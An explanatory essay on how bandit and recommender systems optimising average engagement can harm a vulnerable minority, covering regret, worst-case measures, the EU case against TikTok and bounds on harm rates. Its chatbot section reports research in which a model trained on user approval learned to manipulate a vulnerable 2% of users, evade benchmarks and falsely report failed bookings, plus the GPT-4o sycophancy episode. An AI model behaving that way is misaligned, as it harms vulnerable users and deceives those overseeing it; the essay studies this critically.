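# Protecting the worst-off users in adaptive recommendation and bandit systems

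## How recommenders and bandits learn, and what an average leaves out

A recommender system is software that chooses what each user sees, such as the next video, the order of posts in a feed, or the top headline on a news page. Many of these systems keep adjusting their choices to users' reactions, and the usual mathematical model of this process is the multi-armed bandit. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, receives the result of that option only, and learns from the results which to pick next. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay out differently.

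Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the bandit problem to work from 1933 on medical trials, where the aim was to get useful data with as little harm as possible to the patients. The prominent modern uses are online, where the options are articles, advertisements, page layouts or films.

### Arms, reward and regret

A news site, for example, may have several candidate headlines for the same slot. Each headline is an arm, and the reward, the number the system tries to increase, is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. In each round, a visitor arrives, the algorithm picks a headline, and the site records whether the visitor clicks. Nobody finds out whether that visitor would have clicked on one of the other headlines. The algorithm therefore has to spend some rounds on arms that look inferior, because their poor results so far may be due to chance (exploration),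 but it gets most of its clicks by using the arm that looks best (exploitation).

Regret is the standard score for how well an algorithm manages this. It is the reward lost compared with having always used the best arm. If m is the mean reward of the best arm, and μ(aₜ) is the mean reward of the arm that the algorithm picks in round t, then regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·m − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

If two headlines have true click rates of 0.30 and 0.20, and 150 out of 1,000 visitors get the weaker one, regret is 150 × 0.10, or 15 clicks.

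A popular way to keep regret low is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, which Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, credit to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins. In UCB1, a common version, the algorithm tries each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that arm. The second term accounts for uncertainty about the arm, so it is large when the arm has had few tries and shrinks with more tries.

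Suppose that after 100 rounds, headline X has been shown 80 times and clicked 24 times, an average of 0.30, while headline Y has been shown 20 times and clicked 4 times, an average of 0.20. The allowance is √(9.21/80) ≈ 0.34 for X and √(9.21/20) ≈ 0.68 for Y. Adding each allowance to its average gives scores of 0.64 for X and 0.88 for Y, so the next visitor sees Y, even though its average is lower. If Y's average stays at 0.20, about 29 visitors in a row see Y before its score drops below X's.

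The rule makes sense because an arm can top the list only if its average reward so far is high or the algorithm has so little data on it that another try would be informative. Slivkins proves that with K arms the regret of UCB1 grows no faster than about √(K·T·log T), and that no algorithm can guarantee better than about √(K·T) on every problem. Regret per visitor therefore shrinks towards zero as visitors accumulate. This is a strong result, but regret is a sum over all visitors. If the true click rates are 0.30 and 0.20, the 29 visitors who got Y add 2.9 lost clicks to that sum. It doesn't record who they were, which is fine for headlines but matters for drugs or for material that makes some people ill.

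### A recommender is a bandit with facts about the user

A plain bandit looks for one arm that is best overall. A recommender usually has some information about each user, such as location, age or past clicks, and can pick different arms for different people. It then learns a policy, which is a rule that maps this information to what the user sees. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, and the information about the user is the context.

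*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes LinUCB, an algorithm for choosing news articles for Yahoo's front page. In each round, LinUCB uses a separate linear formula for each available article to predict the chance of a click from numbers describing the current user and the article. Like UCB, it then adds a bonus for uncertainty, but this bonus also depends on the user and is larger when few similar users have seen the article. LinUCB shows the article with the highest total and updates only that article's formula according to whether the user clicks. On a log of more than 33 million events, it got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that didn't use information about the user.

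Later versions replace the linear formula with any prediction model that can learn from past data. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, give a general method of this kind that refits the model only a few times over the life of the system. They still measure success by regret summed over all rounds, but their analysis also yields a bound that holds for every context separately. This is an improvement, since a small group with unusual features could fare badly without changing the total much. The bound doesn't cover each individual, though, because a context is a description that many people can fit, and the bound applies to their average reward.

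### Three policies for a million users

Suppose a platform with a million users must choose among three policies, and each user's week can be scored in units of benefit, with negative scores for harm. The numbers in this example are made up. Working recommenders don't have a measure this good and rely on clicks and watch time.

| Policy | Most users | Everyone else | Mean weekly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
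| A | 990,000 people at +1 | 10,000 people at −20 | 0.79 |
| B | 1,000,000 people at +0.70 | nobody | 0.70 |
| C | 999,000 people at +0.75 | 1,000 people at −40 | about 0.709 |

A has a higher mean than B, but it severely harms 10,000 people. Under A, 990,000 people are each 0.30 better off than under B, a total gain of 297,000 units a week, and the other 10,000 are each 20.7 worse off, a total loss of 207,000. Subtracting the loss from the gain leaves A ahead by 90,000 units a week across the platform, or 0.09 per user.

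C also beats B on the mean, but by a much smaller margin. It harms fewer people than A does, but more severely. Someone who counts the people harmed will therefore prefer C to A, while someone who looks only at the worst outcome will prefer A. Both would rank B first, but the aim to "avoid severe harm" does not settle the order of A and C.

A bandit could learn which of the three to use, with weekly benefit as the reward. The best arm is defined as the one with the highest mean reward, so A is best, and every user who gets B adds 0.09 to regret. If the system settled on B for good, its regret would grow in proportion to the number of users. By the usual standard, that would be failure rather than caution. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent as failing to learn unless its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A well-designed standard bandit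 will find A, given enough users, and it is working as intended when it does.

Personalisation can sometimes solve this. If the system could recognise the 10,000 vulnerable people from their features, it could give them B and everyone else A, for a mean of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.997. That is higher than the mean of any of the three policies, and it harms nobody. An ordinary contextual bandit would optimise towards this solution without any instruction about safety, because it has the highest average. The problem is harder when vulnerable users look just like the rest in the data. The algorithm can then only choose one treatment for the whole group, and A has the higher mean. A different choice requires a different objective, such as CVaR, the average outcome within the worst share of users.

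### Four meanings of "worst case"

"Worst case" has several meanings in the technical literature, so an obvious response to policy A, that the system should attend to the worst case, is ambiguous. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2014 paper, already describes both methods that guard against a wrong model of the environment and methods that guard against bad outcomes under a correct one. For systems that serve many people at once, the phrase has at least four meanings, and a guarantee under one may offer no protection under the others.

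The meaning closest to the example is **the worst-off people**, the users who fare worst under a fixed policy. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) discusses a drug trial in which each round is a different patient. Low average regret then means high average welfare, but the average can be high even if the first patients fared badly because of careless testing. The paper also shows that standard UCB has no meaningful guarantee when welfare is measured by the geometric mean instead of the ordinary mean, because the geometric mean falls steeply when anyone's expected reward is close to zero.

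A weekly score is a sum, so it can also hide **the worst moments of one person's use**. Policy B's +0.70 could consist of seven days at +0.10, or of six days at +0.45 and one day at −2.00, and the table above would look the same. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) gives the example of a traveller with an important meeting, who might prefer a route that takes slightly longer on average but varies little. This preference concerns the traveller's own bad days and involves no comparison between people.

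These two meanings are easy to confuse because their formulas can be identical. The low end of an arm's reward distribution consists of different users if each round is a new user, but of one user's sessions if each round is that user's next session. A theorem about the worst 5% of rewards therefore covers the worst-off users in the first case and one user's worst sessions in the second.

An average also leaves out **the worst runs of the learning algorithm**. Learning involves luck, so the same algorithm on the same site can have very different regret from one run to the next. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) studied algorithms that achieve the lowest possible expected regret, which grows only with the logarithm of T. They proved that, for many common types of reward, the probability of a regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x, up to regrets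 as large as a fixed fraction of T. In a typical high-regret run, the best arm's first few results happen to be low, so the algorithm moves to other arms. It then rarely tries the best arm, so it takes a very long time to correct the error.

Fan and Glynn show that increasing exploration by a factor of 1 + b thins the regret tail to about 1/x^(1+b). Ignoring constants, doubling exploration would cut the chance of a regret above 10,000 from on the order of one in 10,000 to on the order of one in 100 million. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) show that the condition behind the 1/x law fails for the general class of bounded rewards, where the tail can be thinner.

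Expected regret averages over many possible runs of an algorithm, but only one of them happens. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) makes this point about clinical trials, in which patients go through a single, irreversible sequence of treatments, and it also applies to a platform's users. Still, a bad run and severe harm to a few people are separate problems. An algorithm that gets stuck on an arm worth +0.60 to everyone, when B was available, accumulates regret of 0.10 per user but hurts nobody badly, while a flawless run that converges on A hurts 10,000 people.

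The remaining meaning is **the worst plausible model of the world**. Here the worry is that the data mislead, or that users change after the policy goes live. Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, define the value of a policy π as

V(π) = min over P of E[q(x, a)]

P ranges over all populations of users within a chosen distance of the one in the logs. The designer decides how to measure distance, and so can treat some changes in the population as more serious than others. The term q(x, a) is the lowest mean reward that action a might plausibly earn from users with features x. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar minimum during learning. Its algorithm tries a new action only if total reward would stay acceptable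 under the least favourable parameters in a set that very probably contains the true ones.

This kind of caution can rule out policy A, but only by accident. If the vulnerable share of users is p, the mean of A is 1 − 21p, which drops below B's 0.70 once p exceeds about 1.43%. A designer who thinks p could be as high as 1.5% gets a worst-case mean of 0.685 for A and chooses B, while one who is confident that p is at most 1.2% gets 0.748, chooses A, and may harm 12,000 people. Better data make the second situation more likely because they narrow the range of plausible models without making any user less vulnerable.

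## How maximising average engagement comes to harm a few users

Engagement (clicks, likes or time spent watching) is an acceptable measure of benefit as long as people mostly watch what they are glad to have watched. It is a poor measure when someone pays close attention to material that makes them feel worse.

### How a reaction becomes a feed

A hypothetical video feed learns from how many seconds people watch. A typical viewer watches a video about loneliness for 10 seconds before swiping on, and a comedy clip for 20. A viewer with depression also watches the comedy clip for 20 seconds, but she watches the loneliness video for 45. The system records the same 45 seconds whether she is looking for company or advice, or is upset and unable to look away.

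A contextual bandit uses her viewing record as input, so after she watches a few such videos, it predicts that she will watch similar ones for a long time and ranks them higher. It can do this without a category for depression, as long as the data show that people with records like hers watch these videos longer. Every comedy clip it shows her instead adds 25 seconds to regret, so an algorithm that is better by the usual standard starts showing her the sad videos sooner.

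So far, only the feed has changed. But if a week of these videos lowers her mood further, she may watch the next one for 60 seconds, and the system will raise its prediction for such videos and rank them higher still. Researchers call this loop between recommendations and preferences "amplification".

Suppose 5,000 of a million users respond like this, and their daily viewing rises from 60 minutes to 90 while everyone else stays at 60. The platform's mean goes from 60 minutes to 60.15. An analyst watching the average sees a rise of 0.25%, which is small and in the direction the company wants.

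Personalisation makes this harm worse when the reward is viewing time, because a system that can recognise vulnerable people is rewarded for showing them more of what holds their attention. If the reward were true benefit, personalisation could help protect them.

### A model of clicks, drifting interests and harm

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) model a version of this loop mathematically in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*. They generously assume that the platform's filter keeps every harmful item out of its recommendations. In their model, harm happens only when a user turns down the recommendations and chooses from everything available, including harmful items elsewhere on the internet.

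Each item v has an appeal s(v) = exp(v·u), where v and u are lists of numbers describing the item and the user's current interests, and v·u is larger the better they match. If the recommended items have total appeal s(E), then

P(click) = s(E) / (s(E) + c)

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × s(H) / s(Ω)

Here c is a constant, s(H) is the total appeal of all harmful items, and s(Ω) is the total appeal of all items. The recommender maximises P(click) − λ·P(harm), where λ is the weight the designer puts on harm.

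Chee and colleagues prove that if users' interests never change, this harm penalty doesn't alter the best policy, which is still to recommend the items most likely to get a click, however large λ is. Any click keeps the user away from harmful items, so maximising clicks also minimises harm.

The result changes once choices affect interests. In the model, the user's interests move on average according to

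u(t+1) = β·u₀ + α·v(t) + (1 − α − β)·u(t)

The item the user has just chosen pulls their interests towards itself with strength α, and their original interests u₀ pull them back with strength β. In an invented example with λ = 1, item X is a dieting video that breaks no rules, and item Y is a cookery video.

| Recommendation | P(click) | Harmful share of the user's own choices | P(harm) | Objective |
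|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, at first | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.560 |
| Y, at first | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.505 |
| X, once interests settle | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.105 | 0.545 |
| Y, once interests settle | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.568 |

At first, X gets more clicks than Y and causes less harm. In the long run X still gets more clicks, but it has made harmful material more attractive to the user, and Y has the higher objective value.

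Finding the better long-run policy requires computing where interests settle under each policy considered. Chee and colleagues do this by applying the update repeatedly until the profile stops changing, and they give a condition under which it always settles at a single point. They also prove that alternating between choosing the best policy for current interests and recomputing where those interests settle can be arbitrarily bad, because each choice treats interests as fixed and so favours the most clickable items, regardless of λ.

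Their own algorithm adjusts the policy π in small steps. At each step it calculates how the objective f would change, including the change that comes through the settled interests ū:

total slope = ∂f/∂π + (∂ū/∂π)ᵀ · ∂f/∂u

ū has no explicit formula, but the implicit function theorem gives its slope as the solution of a set of linear equations. The method may stop at a policy that is only locally best.

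For the test, they took film and user profiles from MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, and counted a film as harmful if its parental guide on the film site IMDb had a "Severe" rating in any category, such as violence or drug use. They used 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres, and set λ to 100. These are the averages for three of the genres:

| Policy | Action: click / harm | Sci-Fi: click / harm | Fantasy: click / harm |
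|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | 0.810 / 0.055 | 0.812 / 0.037 | 0.649 / 0.034 |
| Alternating method | 0.774 / 0.070 | 0.742 / 0.055 | 0.662 / 0.034 |
| Most clickable for original interests | 0.778 / 0.071 | 0.749 / 0.054 | 0.603 / 0.040 |
| Random | 0.487 / 0.162 | 0.385 / 0.129 | 0.223 / 0.082 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 77% is in the combined objective and is measured against random recommendation, a weak baseline. Compared with recommending the most clickable films, the gradient method lowered the probability of harm by roughly 15% to 31%, depending on the genre. It usually got more clicks as well, though in Fantasy the alternating method got more clicks for the same harm.

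The ratings are real, but the users' reactions and the drift in their interests come from the model's equations. The test therefore shows that the algorithm works if people behave as the equations assume, but not whether they do. The algorithm also knows each user's profile from the start, whereas a bandit would have to learn it. Chee and colleagues describe the learning version as an open problem. I would put most weight on the theorem about fixed interests, because the mistake it describes is easy to make in a real system.

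### The European case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of harming users more directly, by recommending damaging material in its feed. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can be harmful when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and says it can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults.

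The legal allegations are that TikTok failed to assess this risk adequately and to reduce it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to do both. The allegations are separate from the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), which concerned features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said such videos could look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. Removing bad content, the usual remedy, would therefore do little to prevent this harm. The Commission also says that TikTok's existing tools don't work, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the "not interested" button stops having an effect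 after a while. *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's stated wish to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and to stop using viewing time as a signal.

TikTok rejects the Commission's preliminary findings. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes* (Dittmer, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok can inspect the evidence and reply, and only a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

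In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined TikTok's 2025 risk report, in which the company acknowledges that repeated viewing of permitted material may harm well-being. TikTok's main countermeasure is a set of "dispersion" models meant to break up runs of similar videos, but the company doesn't say how much repetition they allow. It rates the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many rule-breaking videos it removed. Isola objects, rightly it seems to me, that counts of removed videos can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that break no rules.

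TikTok may have better evidence. According to an internal review that Martin describes and Bloomberg first reported, the company kept about 10% of users as a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old boy who had watched a long run of videos about sadness and suicide before he died by suicide in February 2022. His death can't establish whether the changes would have helped him. But a control group of that size would let TikTok measure how much the changes reduced repetition, both on average and among the most exposed users.

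### What test accounts can and cannot show

Outside researchers usually study a feed by creating accounts, making them behave in a fixed way, and recording what the platform recommends. *Driven into Darkness* (Amnesty International, 2023) used automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown to accounts that had signalled an interest in mental health were on that subject and potentially harmful. This was about ten times the volume shown to accounts that had signalled no such interest. Without that comparison, the videos might just have been common on the platform.

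Dittmer reports that in later Amnesty research, a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some including suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Dittmer writes from Amnesty's side, and TikTok has repeatedly contested such findings.

The Commission had more evidence. Officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and data, and that specialists in mental health and system design had helped them examine about 20,000 videos. They are keeping the specific test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The secrecy is reasonable, but for now it prevents outsiders from checking the work.

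Test accounts are good evidence about how the feed responds to a given pattern of behaviour. They are poor evidence about how many people it harms, which depends on two further quantities:

people harmed = users × share who behave like the test account × share of those whom the feed then harms

Suppose a platform has a million users, and its feed harms a tenth of those who behave like the audit's account. The audit would produce the same results whether 0.5% of users behave that way, in which case 500 people are harmed, or 5% do, in which case 5,000 are.

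A scripted account also has no mood or interests that could shift, so it can't test the part of the loop in which exposure changes the person. An audit that uses scripted accounts may overstate the effect, because real users have other interests and take breaks, or understate it, because an audit lasts hours and people use these feeds for years.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

Unlike a feed, which has to choose among existing videos, a chatbot can write a reply to suit one person. If its developer trains it on users' approval, the same loop can produce sycophancy (excessive agreement, flattery or validation).

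Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model, talk to simulated users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from another language model. They then trained Llama to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle. In one setting, the user told a chatbot therapist about an urge such as taking drugs or stealing. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, Llama learned to encourage these urges within a few cycles.

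In the more important experiment, only 2% of the users responded this way. Their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to treat everyone else properly, because doing so earned the most approval. Out of 100 users, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals and one that encourages everyone gets 2, but a model that can tell the two groups apart gets 100. The targeting appeared even when the profiles didn't mention gullibility.

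Standard tests did not detect the harm when 2% of users were vulnerable. The trained model scored no differently from the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking task, however, the chatbot stopped falsely reporting that failed bookings had gone through and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

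The users were simulated, and the researchers had written some of them to be vulnerable. The result therefore applies in practice only if some real users also reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues argue that a very small minority would be enough, and events soon made this more plausible.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),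 says the company had paid too little attention to how users' interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before launch, but offline evaluations had found no problem and users had rated it well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on randomly chosen groups. OpenAI launched the model because these good average ratings outweighed the testers' concerns, which turned out to be correct.

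Later research suggests that the incentive wasn't limited to one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Users also preferred sycophantic replies, so training on their ratings can make models more sycophantic. Recognising sycophancy may give users little protection, since participants in the focus groups behind *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) who recognised overt sycophancy still felt drawn to it.

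There are also signs that models are more sycophantic towards distressed people. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models are more sycophantic when a message has emotional context. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, describes conversations in which users voiced fear about what they were experiencing and the assistant kept affirming a delusional interpretation. These are individual reports and don't show how often this happens. None of this later work shows that a deployed chatbot has learned to single out a vulnerable minority, as the model of Williams and colleagues did. However, the benchmark results from Williams and colleagues suggest that ordinary testing could miss such a chatbot.

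### Why small average effects don't settle the question

The best objection to this argument is that studies of social media and well-being tend to find small effects. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. That finding is correlational, but experiments also point to modest effects. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that paying randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks raised their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another).

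These results are good evidence against the claim that social media makes most people miserable, but much weaker evidence about its effects on a small group. If the feed lowered the well-being of the 5,000 users in a million from the earlier example by 20 points on a 100-point scale, which would be a disaster for each of them, the population mean would fall by 0.1 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points, that is 0.005 standard deviations, one-eighteenth of the effect in the Facebook experiment. A trial would need about 630,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

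A small average loss limits how many users can have been badly harmed, but only if nobody benefits. In that case, a mean loss of 0.1 points means that at most 0.5% of users can have lost 20 points. But many people enjoy these products. If the other 995,000 users each gained 0.2 points, the study would show an average gain of about 0.1 points, even though the same 5,000 people were just as badly off.

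Studies that follow individuals find that social media affects people differently. Beyens and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Social Media on Well-Being Differs from Adolescent to Adolescent*, asked adolescents about their social media use and mood six times a day for a week. After passive use, such as scrolling, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. Feeling worse after scrolling is much milder than severe harm, so the 10% figure doesn't estimate how many people a feed seriously harms.

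## Defining severe harm and measuring how many users suffer it

The claim that a feed severely harms 0.5% of its users is incomplete unless the analyst also states what each user's outcome was compared with, what evidence of harm was accepted, and whether the 0.5% is a share of people, sessions or videos shown. The same feed can look safe or dangerous depending on these choices.

### Past a fixed line, or worse than under the default policy

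An absolute threshold counts every user whose outcome reaches a fixed cutoff, such as the start of the severe range on a depression questionnaire. This is easy to explain and audit. But it includes people who would have been severely depressed whatever the platform showed them, and it misses people who get much worse but remain just short of the cutoff.

The harm rate compares how each person fares under the new policy with how they would have fared under the default, so it excludes people whose depression is unrelated to the new policy. It also excludes anyone whom the default would harm just as badly. A platform could therefore replace a harmful default with an equally harmful policy and truthfully report a harm rate of zero.

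The harm rate also ignores the size of a loss. Suppose a platform's default is policy A from the first example, which gives 990,000 people +1 and 10,000 people −20, and the platform switches to policy B, which gives everyone +0.70. The switch ends all the severe harm, but its harm rate is 99% because 990,000 people each lose 0.30 units.

Combining the two definitions avoids this problem. A person then counts as harmed if their outcome is past the threshold under the new policy but would not have been under the default. With the threshold at −10 units, switching from A to B harms nobody, and switching from B to A harms 1% of users. The combined definition also suits the statistical methods below, most of which require outcomes to be classed as good or bad, because "bad" can mean "past the threshold". It still leaves out users who would be past the threshold under both policies, so a designer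 should also report the total number past the threshold under the new policy.

*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the harm rate from definitions of harm based on a negative average effect and from those based on whether, looking back, a treatment caused one person's bad outcome. The last kind is useful at an inquest, but a designer choosing between policies needs the harm rate. Yan and colleagues add that harm is a normative notion, and statistics can't settle whether an hour of lost sleep, for example, counts as harm.

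### Exposure or outcome

A platform can log every harmful item it shows, so measures of exposure are quick and cover all users. They work badly when harm comes from repetition, as the European Commission alleges it does on TikTok. They also count a video about grief the same way whether it comforts or distresses the viewer.

Even judging a single item is hard. Clinicians who graded chatbot replies for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

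Outcomes such as mood, sleep or self-harm reflect harm more directly than exposure does, but measuring them takes surveys or health records. These arrive late and cover few people, and the users who fare worst may be the first to stop answering surveys. A designer therefore needs exposure measures for daily monitoring and outcome measures to check that exposure tracks real harm.

### Impressions, sessions or people

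Measuring how many users a policy harms requires counting users, not impressions (single showings of an item) or sessions. Suppose 1,000 users each watch 1,000 videos, and 1,000 of the million videos shown are harmful. The rate per impression is 0.1%, which could mean that every user saw one harmful video, or that one user saw only harmful videos and the others saw none. Counting by session would reveal that one user's harmful sessions, but it would miss harm that builds up over weeks, and it gives heavy users more weight because they have more sessions.

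In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress, which show how much the choice of unit matters. The last column multiplies the user rates by the 800 million weekly users reported in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
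| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicidal intent, the message rate is a third of the user rate, even though the message rate includes both explicit and implicit signs and the user rate includes only explicit ones. Gizmodo converts the message rate to about nine million messages a week. One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

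The share of users affected also depends on the period measured. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week. The user base has also grown. *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, puts it at more than a billion. If that many people are active each week and the rate has not changed, 1.5 million people now show these signs each week.

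These figures count people in distress, not people harmed by ChatGPT. Some were in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. The figures also don't show how many people got a bad reply. OpenAI scored its model at 91% on a test using conversations chosen for being difficult, and it warns that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use. ABC7 News reports that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time, which would suggest about 108,000 failures a week, but that 9% matches the test's error rate and so may not apply to ordinary use.

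### Why nobody can observe the harm rate

To know whether a policy harmed someone, an analyst would need that person's outcomes under both the new policy and the default over the same period, but each person experiences only one policy. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomised trial doesn't solve it, because it shows how many people do well under each policy but not whether they are the same people.

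In *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) compare two groups of patients. A drug benefits 80% of the first group and harms 20%, while it benefits 60% of the second and makes no difference to the rest. The average effect is the same. If half of the unaffected patients would have done well with or without the drug, the trial data are also the same, with 20% of each group doing well without the drug and 80% with it.

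The data do set limits, however. Suppose 75% of users do well under the default and 80% under the new policy, and let h be the percentage who do well under the default but badly under the new policy. The totals then fix every other cell:

| | Well under new policy | Badly under new policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well under default | 75 − h | h | 75 |
| Badly under default | 5 + h | 20 − h | 25 |
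| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

No cell can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 20. At h = 0, the new policy helps 5% of people and harms nobody. At h = 20, it helps 25% and harms 20%. Both produce the same trial result. In general, if p₀ is the share who do well under the default and p₁ the share who do well under the new policy,

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

A larger trial would measure p₀ and p₁ more precisely but would leave this gap as wide as before.

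### Narrowing the range

Information about users can close part of the gap. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, applies the same limits separately to each group of similar users and then averages them. He proves that the result is the narrowest range the data allow without further assumptions. Here is an invented case with the same overall rates of 75% and 80%:

| Group | Share of users | Well under default | Well under new policy | Possible harm rate |
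|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing users | 75% | 95% | 90% | 5% to 10% |
| Recent users | 25% | 15% | 50% | 0% to 15% |
| Everyone | 100% | 75% | 80% | 3.75% to 11.25% |

The range has narrowed from 0%–20% to 3.75%–11.25%. The rise in the lower limit matters more than the drop in the upper limit, because it means that the new policy harms at least 37,500 people in a million despite its better average.

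Kallus analysed a French experiment on job counselling for unemployed people. Moving them from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share in work within six months. Without personal data, the results were consistent with the change harming nobody. Adding data such as people's characteristics before the programme raised the lower limit on the share harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must lose out. The method can't identify these people, only groups that do worse on average, and its results apply only to the population in the study.

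An assumption about how a person's two outcomes are related narrows the range further. Wu and colleagues express the harm rate in terms of their correlation ρ:

harm rate = p₀(1 − p₁) − ρ·√(p₀(1 − p₀)·p₁(1 − p₁))

With 75% and 80%, the harm rate is 0.15 − 0.173ρ. If people who do well under one policy are at least as likely as others to do well under the other policy, ρ is zero or more and the harm rate is at most 15%. An expert who believed that ρ was between 0.3 and 0.6 would estimate a harm rate of 4.6% to 9.8%. The maximum harm rate of 20% requires that nobody does badly under both policies, which is hard to believe of any large platform.

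A positive correlation ρ is plausible in medicine, where healthier patients tend to do better on any treatment. Assuming one is less safe for a feed that learns from viewing time, since a vulnerable minority may react in the opposite way to everyone else. No trial can check the assumption, so it is better to report the harm rate for several values of ρ than to pick one.

### Harm that arrives by different routes

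A new video ranking rule might upset users through what it shows, and might also keep them up late by making them watch longer. Yan and colleagues divide such harms into direct and indirect. In this example, the harm would be direct if a user did worse with the new videos even with her viewing time unchanged, and indirect if the change in viewing time itself made her worse off. A cap on viewing time would address only the indirect harm.

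The two routes can also cancel each other out. Yan and colleagues describe a population in which the direct route harms one half and the indirect route offsets that harm, while the reverse happens to the other half. The total harm rate is zero, even though each route alone harms 50% of people. A platform that removed the indirect route would leave half its users worse off than under the default.

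Yan and colleagues applied the method to a US housing experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. The adults' mental health improved on average, but they estimate that at least 27% of adults did worse through routes other than neighbourhood poverty. For harm through neighbourhood poverty, the range was 0% to 97%, which is almost uninformative.

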